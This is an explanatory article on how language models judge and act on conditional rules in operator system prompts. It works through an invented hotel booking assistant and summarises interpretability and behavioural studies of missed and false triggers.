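# How language models handle conditional instructions that depend on context they must infer

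## What a conditional instruction asks of a model

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text, and many companies now use one to answer customers, sell to them and take their bookings. Before the first customer writes, the company gives the model a system prompt, a text that sets out its role and rules. The operator is the company or developer that writes the system prompt and deploys the model. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the term "operator". The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's equivalent document for its own models, uses "developer" instead and reserves "system" for messages that OpenAI itself adds.

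Many of the rules in a system prompt are conditional instructions, which call for an action only when some condition holds. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, write the general form as "if P(x) then A else B". In a customer service prompt, the "else" is usually unwritten and means that the model should carry on as though the rule were not there. A line of code could check some of these conditions, but the harder ones require the model to infer whether they hold.

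Take an invented hotel, the Alder, whose booking assistant runs on this system prompt:

> You are the booking assistant of the Alder Hotel. You can look up, change and cancel bookings.
>
> 1. If a guest is bringing a child under three, offer a free cot.
> 2. Saver bookings are non-refundable unless the hotel has changed the guest's room or dates. In that case, refund in full on request.
> 3. If a guest arrives on a public holiday in the country where they live, offer the holiday dinner at half price.
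> 4. If a guest is distressed, offer to bring in the duty manager, and make no other offers.
> 5. Late check-out is for members of the Alder Club.
> 6. Reply in formal English, and give every price with tax included.

The assistant is an agent because it can call tools (here, the booking database) as well as talk. The function that cancels a booking is a write tool, meaning one that changes a record, unlike a function that only looks up a booking. A real hotel would have more than six rules, and many operators paste in a whole policy document, which sets out the business rules an agent must follow.

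### Where the deciding fact comes from

The cot rule depends on something the guest says. "We're coming with our two-year-old" is enough to tell whether the rule applies. This is the easiest case, but it is harder than it looks because a guest who has never read the rule has no reason to give a child's age, and may only mention a pushchair. Anthropic asks Claude to assume that the customer may be unable to see the operator's instructions.

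To apply the Saver rule, the model has to open the booking, find the rate, and read far enough to learn whether the hotel has moved the guest. The club rule also depends on a record, but a guest can simply claim to be a member. Anthropic lets operators tell a model to trust customers more, for example by believing what they say about their occupation. The Alder's prompt has no such line, so it is sensible to check. If a note in the booking reads "refund this guest", the note is evidence about what has happened so far and has no authority of its own. Both companies' documents treat text returned by a tool this way, and OpenAI makes an exception only where an instruction with proper authority delegates some to it.

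The holiday rule requires general knowledge. Suppose a guest from Bergen books for 17 May. A model will treat this as an ordinary date unless it recognizes that Bergen is in Norway and that 17 May is Constitution Day, a public holiday there. None of this is in the prompt, and the guest is unlikely to mention it. The database may hold the guest's address, but it has no calendar of Norwegian holidays.

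Whether a guest is distressed is a matter of judgement that no look-up can settle, and two experienced receptionists might disagree about the same message. The Alder could have written "if the guest uses the word *upset*", which anyone could check, but that rule would miss most upset guests. The constitution describes this trade-off. Clear rules are predictable and make violations easier to see, but they often fail to anticipate every situation. Judgement adapts to new cases but is less predictable.

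A single condition can depend on more than one of these sources. To apply the holiday rule, the model must get the guest's country from the conversation or the booking and the holiday from general knowledge. If either is missing, it can't tell whether the condition is met. Other conditions require no information about the guest. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) defines conditional constraints as ones triggered either by the input or by the model's own output. The tax half of the last Alder rule is triggered by the output, because it applies once the model's reply contains a price.

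### Conditional rules without the word "if"

Only three of the six Alder rules contain an "if". The Saver rule uses "unless". The club rule has no connective and reads like a statement of fact, but it means the model should grant late check-out if the guest is a member and refuse it otherwise.

English has many other ways to do this. *MemFail* (2026), a set of stress tests for the memory systems of language models, lists "only when", "except when", "whenever" and "only after" among them. It also describes how to hide a conditional completely, by putting the behaviour in one sentence and the circumstances in another, linking them with a loose phrase such as "most of the time it happens", and placing unrelated sentences in between. An operator could do this by accident. A page of background on the Alder might mention its club members, then the breakfast hours, then that some guests keep their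 rooms until two, then the car park, and then that "it's usually the club people". A human trainee would probably understand that late checkout is for club members.

Published prompts show the same variety. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* include a block of product information "in case the person asks", a condition that applies to the whole block. Another rule covers questions about "anything not explicitly mentioned here", so the model must check that something is absent from the text. Another line begins "When relevant" and leaves the whole condition to the model's judgement.

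Some rules leave out a condition. "Reply in formal English" looks unconditional until a guest writes in French, a case almost identical to one Anthropic discusses. The operator may have meant "be formal" without considering French speakers, or may have wanted English whatever the guest's language. If the prompt gives no clue, Claude might answer formally in both languages.

### The steps of following a conditional rule

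To follow a conditional instruction, a model has to notice that the instruction may apply, get the facts, judge whether the condition is met, work out which rules take precedence and whether any exceptions apply, and then either act on the instruction or leave it alone. A single conversation at the Alder shows how each step can go wrong.

A guest from Bergen has two bookings for 17 May, one for themselves and one for their father. They write that their father died on Tuesday and that they will still come, alone. They wonder whether they could get the money back for the other room. The record for the father's room shows the Saver rate and, further down, a note that the hotel moved the booking in March from a sea-view room to one over the courtyard. The right response is to cancel and refund the father's room, keep the other booking, offer to put the guest in touch with the duty manager, and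 not mention dinner.

**Noticing.** The guest has not used the words "refund", "Saver" or "distressed", so a model could reply with condolences and a general remark about cancellations and never connect the message to the Saver rule. Making that connection requires what psychologists call prospective memory, which is remembering to carry out an intention at the right moment. Retrospective memory is recalling something when asked. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. A model that could recite the Saver rule on request may still fail to apply it when a grieving guest mentions money. Its owner would want to know whether the model had lost the rule or had not noticed that it applied, because the remedies differ.

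To get the facts, the model has to look up the father's booking. It might guess instead, or it might open the guest's own booking, find a flexible rate there, and conclude that the Saver rule doesn't apply. It might also stop reading at "Saver" and miss the note about the move.

**Judging the condition.** Even when the model has the note, it must decide whether a move from the sea side to the courtyard side counts as the hotel having "changed the guest's room". It plainly does, but a model could reason that nothing has changed because both rooms are doubles. A model can also have the deciding fact and ignore it in its answer, as Li, Krishnan and Padman found in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026).

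The model must also work out which exceptions apply and which rules take precedence. The move lifts the ban on refunds. The holiday rule's condition is met because the guest lives in Norway and arrives on a Norwegian public holiday, so on its own that rule calls for offering half-price dinner. But the distress rule forbids other offers. Qi and colleagues would call this prohibition a meta constraint, a rule that governs other rules. A model that misses it will express sympathy and then offer the dinner.

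General principles about whose instructions come first do not help much here. In OpenAI's procedure, the model gathers every instruction that might be relevant, then discards any that conflicts with a higher authority, that a later message at the same level has superseded, or that looks like a mistake. This procedure settles conflicts of authority, but the two hotel rules have the same author and appear in the same message, so only the wording of the distress rule decides between them. If the hotel had forgotten to write "and make no other offers", the model would have had to rely on what the hotel presumably wanted. OpenAI also asks for this, under the heading of respecting the letter and spirit of instructions.

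The model must now act by calling the write tool on the right booking. It could cancel both rooms by mistake, or handle the money correctly but leave out the duty manager. It could also promise a refund and never issue it, which may be the worst outcome for the guest, who will not find out for weeks.

A model should leave a rule alone when its condition isn't met. No child is coming and nobody has asked about late check-out, so the rules about those should have no effect on the reply. Most rules don't apply in most conversations, so this is what a model has to do with most of its rules, most of the time. It can still help the guest with other requests. If they ask for a florist near the hotel, no Alder rule covers the question, and Anthropic's default for such cases is to be helpful and to judge what falls within the spirit of the operator's instructions.

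A condition is unresolved when the available facts neither establish it nor rule it out. Suppose the record held no note, and the guest wrote only that "you already messed us about once over that room". The hotel may have changed the room, or the guest may be remembering a slow reply to an email. A rule of the form "if P then A" does not specify what to do in such a case. Anthropic tells Claude to assume that the operator is not taking part in the conversation live, so the model cannot rely on the operator for an answer, but it can ask the guest, look for another record or fetch the duty manager.

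How hard a model should try to establish the context depends on the consequences of a mistake. An unneeded offer of a cot only adds a sentence, so a model unsure of a child's age can make the offer anyway, whereas a mistaken refund loses money. OpenAI recommends that agents be cautious when a user's goals are unclear, to limit harm that can't be reversed. Anthropic wants Claude to ask about genuine ambiguity, but also considers it annoying to ask more questions than a simple task needs. These two demands are compatible, but the model has to judge when a question is needed.

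### Missed triggers and false triggers

These failures all produce one of two errors, except when the model picks the right rule but carries out the action badly. In a missed trigger, the condition holds but the model does not act on the rule. For example, it does not mention a cot to the parents of a two-year-old. In a false trigger, the condition does not hold but the model acts on the rule anyway. For example, it puts a guest through to the duty manager when the guest is only mildly irritated about parking.

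*ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) uses the terms under-triggering and over-triggering instead, and applies them to exceptions. An error about an exception is also the opposite error about the main rule. If the model refuses to refund the father's room, it has missed the exception for changed rooms and also enforced a ban that did not apply. Anyone counting errors therefore has to say whether they are counting errors about the exception or about the main rule.

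Tests of conditional instructions have to count both failures to act when the condition holds and actions taken when it doesn't. If an assistant told to offer a cot to families with a baby offered one to every guest, it would still get full marks on a test that included only families with babies. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues include cases in which the model should stay silent.

### Two pieces of arithmetic

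The figures here are illustrative and describe no actual model. Suppose a rule applies and the model has five steps to get right, from noticing to acting. If it gets each step right 97% of the time, and the steps succeed or fail independently, it handles the whole case correctly with probability

$$0.97^5 \approx 0.86.$$

A model that is wrong about once in 33 tries at each step gets the whole chain wrong about once in seven tries. To reach 97% accuracy on the whole chain, it would need about 99.4% accuracy at each step.

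Assuming that the steps fail independently is convenient but probably wrong, since a confusing message can spoil several steps at once. The error has a limited effect on the estimate. The chain succeeds 85% of the time if the failures never coincide, because their rates then add up, and 97% of the time if they always coincide. Assuming independence gives a figure close to the lower end of this range.

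The other calculation concerns conditions that rarely hold. Suppose 100 of the Alder's next 1,000 guests are distressed, and the model correctly identifies 95% of them but wrongly classifies 5% of the others as distressed.

| | Acts on the distress rule | Leaves it alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest is distressed | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Guest is not distressed | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

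The rule fires 140 times, and 45 of those firings, nearly a third, are wrong. Calm guests outnumber distressed ones nine to one, so even a small error rate among the calm guests produces many wrong firings. With the same error rates, more than four out of five firings would be wrong if only 10 guests in 1,000 were distressed, and one in twenty would be wrong if half were.

One natural measure of performance is the share of cases in which the model acts when the condition holds and holds back when it does not. *Learning When Skills Work* (2026) defines a measure of this sort. For the Alder, the score is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%, even though a third of the interventions are mistaken. A model that ignored the distress rule altogether would score 90%. A test with equal numbers of distressed and calm guests, though a reasonable design, would make the interventions look far more reliable than they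 would be at the front desk.

Whether 45 false triggers are too many depends on the rule. Offering 45 calm guests the duty manager's help unnecessarily does very little harm, and most hotels would accept that to avoid promoting dinner to bereaved guests. Wrongly refusing 45 refunds would be harder to accept.

### What different kinds of study can show

Some researchers examine one step at a time in controlled experiments. They commonly use minimal pairs, which are two test cases that differ only in the fact that decides the condition. For example, the same family writes the same message, once with a child of two and once with a child of four. If the model offers a cot both times, it is not responding to the child's age. A variant leaves out the deciding fact to see whether the model asks for it or makes it up. Researchers also use fact probes, which are separate questions about the fact on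 which a rule depends, such as whether 17 May is a public holiday in Norway. Together, minimal pairs and fact probes can distinguish a model that lacks the fact from one that has it but fails to use it. The drawback of these experiments is that the cases are short and tidy.

Tests with long prompts and full policy documents show how a model handles the cot rule when it is one of a hundred. These tests are closer to what operators deploy, but when the model fails, it is harder to tell at which step. Tests with a simulated customer run the whole conversation. A second language model plays the guest from a hidden script, the agent talks and uses its tools, and the researchers check the outcome, often by inspecting the database. Such tests can also measure consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate tries. An agent that succeeds 86% of the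 time, independently on each try, succeeds four times in a row only a little over half the time. A database check cannot detect an error that leaves no record, such as a tactless dinner offer.

Other studies examine rules whose wording and purpose lead to different responses, as with the French-speaking guest. The hard part for researchers in these studies is deciding which response was right. Experiments that change the prompt, let the model reason for longer, or move a rule from the prompt into software can show which changes help, at least for the models and rules tested.

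Records from working support desks and booking systems are the only source for how often a condition really arises, and the arithmetic of the distress rule depends on that frequency. These records also underrepresent errors that people don't notice. A wrongly refused refund leads to a complaint and sometimes a lawsuit, but the family that was never told about the cot doesn't know there was anything to complain about.

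## Controlled experiments on judging a condition and acting on it

If the Alder's assistant refuses to refund the father's room, it may have judged that the hotel never changed the room, or it may have judged correctly that the hotel did and refused anyway. The guest sees the same refusal in both cases. A clearer booking record would help a model that misjudged the condition, but it would do little for one that judged it correctly and didn't act on it.

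Researchers can try to distinguish errors in judging a condition from errors in acting on it by looking for the judgement in the model's activations. They can also compare the model's answers to questions about the relevant facts with how it responds to the instruction.

### Finding the judgement inside the model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a digit, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. The last token's activations at the top layer determine which word the model writes next. A model that follows a conditional rule must compute somewhere in these layers whether the condition holds.

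Activation patching helps locate where a model carries a piece of information. A researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt and overwrites some of the activations with the saved ones. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with landmarks. A model normally completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying in activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" shifts the model towards "Paris", those activations must carry something about the landmark, since the two prompts have the same language and grammar.

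Thavarasa and Sukumar used patching on a simple rule: write "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise. Every prompt contains the rule, then eight worked examples, then a new number. They copied activations at the last token only, one layer at a time.

When a prompt ends with 7, the answer is "dog". If replacing one layer's activations with those from a prompt that ends with 3 changes the answer to "cat", the layer matters, but it could carry either the judgement that the condition is false or the word "cat", which the model has already picked. To distinguish these explanations, Thavarasa and Sukumar added prompts with the rule reversed, so that numbers above 5 give "cat". The table shows what should happen to the original answer, "dog", under each explanation.

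| Source of the copied activations | Condition in that prompt | Answer in that prompt | Patched answer if the layer carries the truth value | Patched answer if the layer carries the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, number 3 | false | cat | cat | cat |
| Reversed rule, number 7 | true | cat | dog | cat |
| Reversed rule, number 3 | false | dog | cat | dog |

The most surprising prediction is for the patch from the reversed-rule prompt with a 3. The answer is "dog" both for that prompt and for the run that receives the patch, but if the layer carries the truth value, the patched model should write "cat".

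In Gemma-3-4B, a small open model with 34 layers, the patched answer followed the judgement at layers 20 to 22 in 97 to 100% of cases. At the same layers, patching in activations from the reversed rule with a 7 left the answer "dog" unchanged. At layer 23, the patched answer followed the word instead. The model seems to represent the judgement for a few layers and then replace it with the word it is about to write.

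Thavarasa and Sukumar ran the same test on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B in six languages, including Tamil and Sinhala. They decided in advance that, at the layer their procedure selected, the reversed rule had to change the answer at least 60% of the time when its condition was false and could change it at most 20% of the time when its condition was true. Seventeen of the 18 combinations of model and language met this standard. Qwen3-8B in Tamil reached 57% at the selected layer and passed two layers lower. In Gemma-3-4B, the result also held when they replaced the animals with "block" and "allow" or "flag" and "approve", words an operator might use.

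This argument does not rule out that the middle layers carry the number itself and later layers apply the rule to it, since a copied 3 would produce "cat" under the original rule either way. There is some evidence for the truth value, because patching at the digit's position no longer has any effect by layer 20, so the model has finished using the digit there. Patching between prompts with different thresholds would distinguish the two explanations. One could copy the activations for a 4 from a prompt that says "greater than 3", where the condition holds, into a prompt that says "greater than 5". A layer that carries the truth value should give "dog", and one that carries the number should give "cat". Thavarasa and Sukumar mention such a test but did not run it.

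They also looked for a component that turns the judgement into an action, whatever the action is. They trained a small adjustment to the activations to switch "dog" and "cat". It worked on every held-out case in all three models, but at most 1.3% of the time on "fox" and "owl". In Gemma-3-4B it carried over to Tamil and Chinese prompts, provided the answers were still "dog" and "cat", so it was evidently specific to those two words. Training on two pairs of words at once did not help with "fox" and "owl".

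The failure to find a general routing component is weaker evidence than the result about the truth value, because such a component could still exist. The search covered groups of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and simple linear adjustments of the activations. If the result holds more widely, a tool that monitors or corrects a model's judgement of a condition could work across many rules, while a tool that changes the action might stop working when an operator rewrites "refuse" as "decline".

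Thavarasa and Sukumar's experiment differs greatly from the Alder. All three models are small, and the number is printed in the prompt, so the model has nothing to infer. "Greater than 5" also has an exact answer, unlike "distressed". To interpret the patches, they had to keep only cases that the model answered correctly. Their experiment therefore describes how a model follows a rule when it succeeds, but doesn't show which part breaks when it fails.

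*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on short clinical cases written by physicians and trained a simple classifier on the model's activations. Given one hazardous and one harmless case, the classifier ranked the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time. The model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. These figures measure different things, so the 53-point difference between them isn't meaningful, but the model clearly missed many hazards even though its activations held usable information about them. It is less clear whether the model itself had formed a judgement, because a classifier can pick up a pattern that the model never uses.

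### Asking about the facts and the action separately

Researchers who can't patch a commercial model's activations can still study it by asking it questions. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) does this with 17 fast systems that choose an action without writing out any reasoning. Fourteen are "System One" models, which take a description of a situation and a list of options and return a probability for each option. The other three are ordinary language models with reasoning switched off. To make them work the same way, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to each option. GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers, served as a reference.

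Li and colleagues collected 19,663 test cases, each a single moment in a task. Most come from simulated households, grid worlds and text games, and 3,739 come from customer service. In each case, the system gets the goal, the history so far, any rules, and all the available actions, and it chooses one action. It also answers factual questions about that moment, such as whether the last action succeeded, what the agent is holding, or whether the policy permits a certain action. Each question is asked separately so that no answer can influence another.

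Each case has one of four outcomes. The table gives the percentage of each outcome for GPT-6.1, Gemma-4-31B (the most accurate of the fast systems), and JEV (a commercial System One model).

| Outcome | GPT-6.1 | Gemma-4-31B | JEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fact right, action right | 84.4 | 73.5 | 66.0 |
| Every fact right, action wrong | 9.9 | 15.3 | 17.3 |
| Some fact wrong, action right | 4.0 | 7.6 | 10.4 |
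| Some fact wrong, action wrong | 1.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 |

GPT-6.1 chose the right action in 88.4% of cases. In 85% of the cases where it chose the wrong action, it got every probed fact right. Across the six most accurate systems, including GPT-6.1, that share ranged from 73% to 85%.

Misreading a fact made GPT-6.1 nearly three times as likely to act wrongly. It acted wrongly in about 30% of cases when it had one fact wrong and in about 10% when it had them all right. Misreading was rare, since GPT-6.1 got every fact right in about 94% of cases. If reading had no bearing on action, about 94% of its errors would have occurred in those cases, but the actual share is lower. That share grows as systems become more accurate, partly because the better systems also read better, so more of their cases have every fact right.

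Some of the apparent errors were also not real errors. In the simulated worlds, Li and colleagues could compute whether an action marked wrong was just as good as the one marked correct. Among GPT-6.1's actions that counted as wrong despite correct facts, 34% in the household simulation, 64% in the grid world and 96% in the text game were just as good. The results still support a more modest but useful claim, that a system can answer every question about a situation correctly and then choose badly. A test that only asks about the facts will miss this failure.

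### When the known facts settle the action

A model that answers every probe correctly but acts wrongly may have failed to use what it knew, or it may have lacked a fact that no probe covered. Suppose the probes at the Alder cover the booking's rate and whether the guest wants a refund. Two guests have Saver bookings and want refunds, but the hotel has moved only one of them. The correct probe answers are the same for both guests, so a model could give them and still be unable to tell which guest should get the refund.

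Li and colleagues turned this into a test that needs no model. Take a group $S$ of situations in which the correct probe answers are all the same, and write $G(s)$ for the set of acceptable actions in situation $s$. The probes suffice for that group if

$$\bigcap_{s \in S} G(s) \neq \emptyset,$$

that is, if at least one action is acceptable in every situation in the group. Comparing situations two at a time isn't enough. If the acceptable actions are {refund, ask} in one case, {ask, escalate} in another and {refund, escalate} in a third, any two of the cases share an action, but no action is right in all three.

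In most of the 19,663 cases, the probes are not guaranteed to pass this test. When Li and colleagues added the correct probe answers to a sample of the real cases, accuracy rose by no more than about 7 points for all but two systems. The gain would probably have been larger if the systems had only been failing to use those facts. On the household tasks, giving JEV the next step (such as washing the knife before putting it away) added 16 points, far more than any list of facts did. The headline percentages therefore mix failures to use facts with failures to work out something the probes didn't cover.

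To separate the two, they generated 1,200 new cases in which the probes do determine the action. Each case resembles a system prompt, with a numbered list of four rules, a default, and an instruction to apply the first rule whose condition holds. Half concern a household robot and half a support agent with a refund policy. The record in each case establishes eight yes-or-no facts. Four determine which rule applies, and each of the others suggests a plausible action that no rule calls for. A later event may overturn an earlier fact.

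JEV and Qwen3.8-27B, one of the ordinary models, answered almost every question about the rule facts correctly. The table shows the percentage of the time they then chose the right action.

| What the system received | JEV | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| The record | 79.1 | 79.7 |
| The record and a list of the four relevant facts | 97.4 | 96.7 |
| The record and a list of the four irrelevant facts | 75.1 | 70.5 |
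| A list of all eight facts, without the record | 100 | 99.4 |
| The record and its own earlier answers to the probes | 96.8 | 95.5 |

Both systems could read the record and could apply the rules to a clean list of facts, but they lost about 20 points when they had to do both in one step. Gemma-4-31B, however, scored 99.1% from the record alone, and four of the System One models scored between 95 and 98%. Clef-27B, another System One model, had trouble applying the rules even to the clean list.

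The wrong choices fall into types an operator would recognize. If the Alder told its assistant to apply the first matching rule, acting on a later matching rule instead would be a precedence error. In a distractor error, the model acts on something true that no rule mentions, such as upgrading guests because they are on honeymoon. A false-rule error is a false trigger, and falling back on the default when a rule applies is a missed trigger.

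Of JEV's 251 errors, 125 were precedence errors, 103 were distractor errors, and 23 were retreats to the default. It never applied a rule whose condition was false. OpenAI Decisions, a competing commercial system, made 250 errors, of which 149 were false-rule errors. In at least 131 of those, it had answered all four questions about the rule facts correctly. An operator who compared only the accuracy of the two systems would see almost no difference. At a refund desk, however, JEV might skip the rule that came first, while OpenAI Decisions might pay a refund whose condition was never met.

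Li and colleagues also rewrote the cases to see what had caused the errors. Moving the decisive evidence to the end of the record raised JEV's accuracy by about 8 points, or 11 if the facts appeared in reverse order of the rules. Removing the distracting facts also raised it by about 8. Neither change eliminated the precedence errors, and only a summary of the facts in one place brought JEV back to its performance with the clean list. For Clef-27B, removing the distracting facts added 33 points. A tidier record would help both systems, but Clef would benefit mainly from having less irrelevant material, and JEV from having the relevant facts gathered in one place.

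JEV can do that gathering itself if it gets a second call, as the last row of the table shows. Having code apply the rules to each system's own answers about the facts worked better still, with 99.6% for JEV and 98.7% for Qwen3.8-27B. This is possible only because the rules are explicit and the facts are yes-or-no. No one has code for deciding whether a guest is distressed, so at the Alder this method would cover the refund rule, but the rule about the duty manager would still depend on a model's judgement.

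On these cases, where the probes settle the action, GPT-6.1 behaved differently from the fast systems. It was right 92.8% of the time from the record and 100% from the clean list, but it had all four rule facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors. In most of its errors, it misread a fact and then applied a rule whose condition did not hold. Adding its own answers to the record repeated these misreadings and raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. The 85% from the larger set of cases therefore does not show that a reasoning model usually judges the condition correctly and then ignores its own judgement.

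### Customer-service cases

The customer-service cases come from τ²-bench, which simulates the service desks of an airline and a shop. Li and colleagues turned some of these cases into minimal pairs by editing a single field in a customer's record so that the policy required a different tool call. As a control, they edited a field that made no difference to the required call.

JEV, Clef-27B, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B answered every fact probe correctly on all 374 edited records. But in the 83 matched sets that compare the original record with a relevant and an irrelevant edit, Clef changed its tool call after only 22% of the relevant edits, and Qwen, the best of these four, after 57%. Eikos-27B had the highest rate of any system, 72%, and never changed its call after an irrelevant edit. An assistant with this weakness could correctly report that the hotel had moved the guest and still refuse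 the refund.

Eighty-three sets is a small sample, and the edits don't show what went wrong inside the systems. They do rule out the simplest explanation, that the systems failed to see the changed field. This is probably the most useful experiment in the paper for an operator who wants to know whether a model obeys the exception to the Saver rule, because the operator can edit the booking and see whether the action changes without needing a theory of the failure.

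GPT-6.1 did worse than several fast systems in customer service, mostly because it was cautious. It got 70.9% of actions right, against 84.3% for Eikos-27B. When the next step was a tool call, typically to make a change the customer had just confirmed, GPT-6.1 replied to the customer instead 16.7% of the time and looked something up again another 5.3% of the time. These two behaviours account for 80% of its errors in these cases. Li and colleagues took the correct actions from successful conversations, so they had to count an extra check as wrong. Asking a guest to confirm twice is irritating but far less serious than cancelling the wrong room, yet both errors count equally in the score.

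### Whether the results carry over to agents that reason

A fast system might suit an operator who cares about cost, since GPT-6.1 cost about 73 times as much per case as JEV. But a booking assistant usually has to write replies, and many agents reason in text before they act. Producing text probably changes the errors they make.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, tested JEV on small games in which the best move depends on what a rational opponent will do. In games selected because the move with the best average payoff is wrong, JEV chose correctly 33% of the time, which is chance with three moves. When asked separately what the opponent would do, it was right 90% of the time, and when told the opponent's move, it chose correctly 98% of the time. It chose no better in games where its separate prediction was right than in games where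 it was wrong, so the prediction seems to have played no part in the choice. When code wrote JEV's prediction into a second call, accuracy rose to 94%. A model that reasons in text can do something similar in a single reply, because it can write down what it infers, such as that the hotel moved the guest, and read that before deciding.

Reasoning can also make a model follow a conditional instruction less often both when it shouldn't and when it should. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow group conversations and decide at each point whether an assistant should speak. Without reasoning, the model spoke at 98.9% of the moments that called for silence and missed only 2.6% of those that called for speech. With reasoning, it spoke at only 23.2% of the moments that called for silence but missed 57.9% of those that called for speech. Mendi and Bent then trained the model to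 decide without reasoning. The trained model spoke at 27.6% of the moments that called for silence, slightly more than the untrained model with reasoning, but missed only 7.9% of those that called for speech. The lack of written reasoning therefore doesn't fully explain poor choices, and a model with suitable training might do better without reasoning than an untrained model does with it.

Results on tool use are similarly mixed. In *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), Li, Yue and colleagues asked 18 models which tools a task required and then recorded which tools they used. They scored both the stated and the used tools out of 100 by their overlap with the tools the task needed. On tasks that require a tool, the version of Qwen3-235B without reasoning scored 98.7 when asked and 57.3 when acting, while the version with reasoning scored about 97 on both. But on tasks that need no tool, GPT-5,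 which also reasons, scored 94.2 when asked and 58.5 when acting. It often called a tool on tasks for which it had said, in a separate test, that it needed none.

### Why the two kinds of evidence do not yet join up

The patching and fact-probe experiments together suggest, but neither shows, that the model judges the condition in its middle layers and that, when it goes wrong, the later layers fail to pass the judgement on. Thavarasa and Sukumar studied only cases in which the model answered correctly. Li and colleagues studied failures, but in other, mostly much larger systems, and only by observing their behaviour. A correct answer to a fact probe shows that a system can produce the fact when asked, but not that the fact was present in the activations when the system chose its action. JEV's games suggest that it may not have been. Connecting the two findings would require patching a model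 in cases where it answers the probes correctly but acts wrongly.

Of the studies covered here, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this kind of experiment, because it measured activations, answers and actions in one model. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b, an open model that reasons in text, steer through a small grid with a key and a locked door. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. From the activations, the researchers estimated where the model believed it was, and from its choices, they estimated how much it valued each neighbouring square. They then calculated how much less value an action had than the best action given that belief. This loss averaged 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. These figures are rough, because before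 reasoning the estimated values predicted only 29% of the model's moves on new positions, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

Their attempts to change the action are more informative. When they added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second choice was correct, the model nearly always switched if it had been undecided, and it switched 62.5% of the time even when it had been at least 95% confident. Nudging the activations towards a chosen action worked in 3.6% of cases, no better than a random nudge. Replacing all the activations of the last 12 tokens at one layer redirected the action about a fifth of the time. Thavarasa and Sukumar could change nearly every answer by patching a single token, but their model did not write out any reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b the earlier reasoning stays in place after the patch, so the model may work out the same action from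 it again.

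## Experiments that leave out the facts a rule depends on

In Li and colleagues' generated cases, the record contained every fact needed to apply the rules. A booking assistant often starts without some of those facts. For example, when the Alder guest complained of being "messed about" over a room, the assistant was unsure whether the exception to the Saver rule applied.

When a model isn't given a fact that a rule depends on, it has four options. It can look for the fact in a record, infer it from what it already knows, ask someone, or hold back by declining to act or handing the case to a person.

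### What a question is worth

If a record might hold the answer, the model should nearly always look there first, because a look-up costs the guest a second or two of waiting. After that, the choice depends on how sure the model is and what a mistake would cost. Suppose the model thinks the condition holds with probability $p$. Acting on the rule when the condition fails costs $F$, ignoring the rule when the condition holds costs $M$, and asking costs $Q$. If the answer will be reliable, the expected costs are

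$$\text{act: } (1-p)F \qquad \text{leave alone: } pM \qquad \text{ask: } Q,$$

and the model should ask when $Q$ is smaller than both of the others.

In an example with invented costs, a mistaken refund costs the hotel €200, a mistaken refusal costs €300 in compensation and lost business, and asking a question costs €2 because it tries the guest's patience. If the guest's remark makes the model 60% sure that the hotel changed the room, refunding has an expected cost of €80 and refusing has one of €180. Asking costs less than either until the model is more than 99% sure whether the hotel changed the room.

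The result is different for the cot rule. If a needless offer costs 50 cents, a missed one €10, and a question €2 as before, the model should never ask, because offering a cot costs at most 50 cents. It should offer one whenever there is at least about a 5% chance that a child under three is coming.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes a similar test for agents, in which an agent asks only when the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about what the user wants and improve the agent's use of its tools. Both tests assume that the answer will be reliable. Parents know their child's age and have no reason to lie, but a guest who wants €200 back has a reason to claim that their room was changed. If the booking doesn't show whether it was, the duty manager is a better person to ask, and the refund should wait.

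### Contradicted and unresolved conditions

A model can mistake an unresolved condition for a false one. Suppose a hotel guest claims to have changed rooms, but the booking contains no note of it. The missing note contradicts the claim if the hotel's software logs every move automatically, but it is only weak evidence if receptionists enter moves by hand and sometimes forget. Database designers call treating anything a database doesn't list as false the closed-world assumption. The model can't tell from the booking whether that assumption is safe, but an operator could tell it in one line of the system prompt.

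In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 904 problems in which written rules decide a case. The problems were drawn from policy questions, contracts, administrative regulations and basketball transactions. The evidence may support a condition, contradict it or leave it unresolved, and the model's reasoning has to judge each relevant condition correctly. They collected 16 answers per problem from each model and checked the decision and its stated grounds separately.

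In one example, two answers both correctly reject a claim. The first rejects it for missing a deadline, overlooking a valid waiver. The second takes the waiver into account and rejects the claim because it isn't covered. A model that reasons in the first way would presumably also reject a late claim that had both a waiver and coverage.

On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions had incomplete grounds, ranging from 24.8% for the best model to 76.7% for the worst. These figures cover supported, contradicted and unresolved conditions together. Among these answers, about 32% omitted a required judgement about a condition or got one wrong, and about 45% failed to base a judgement on the rule that governs it. More than a third failed in more than one way.

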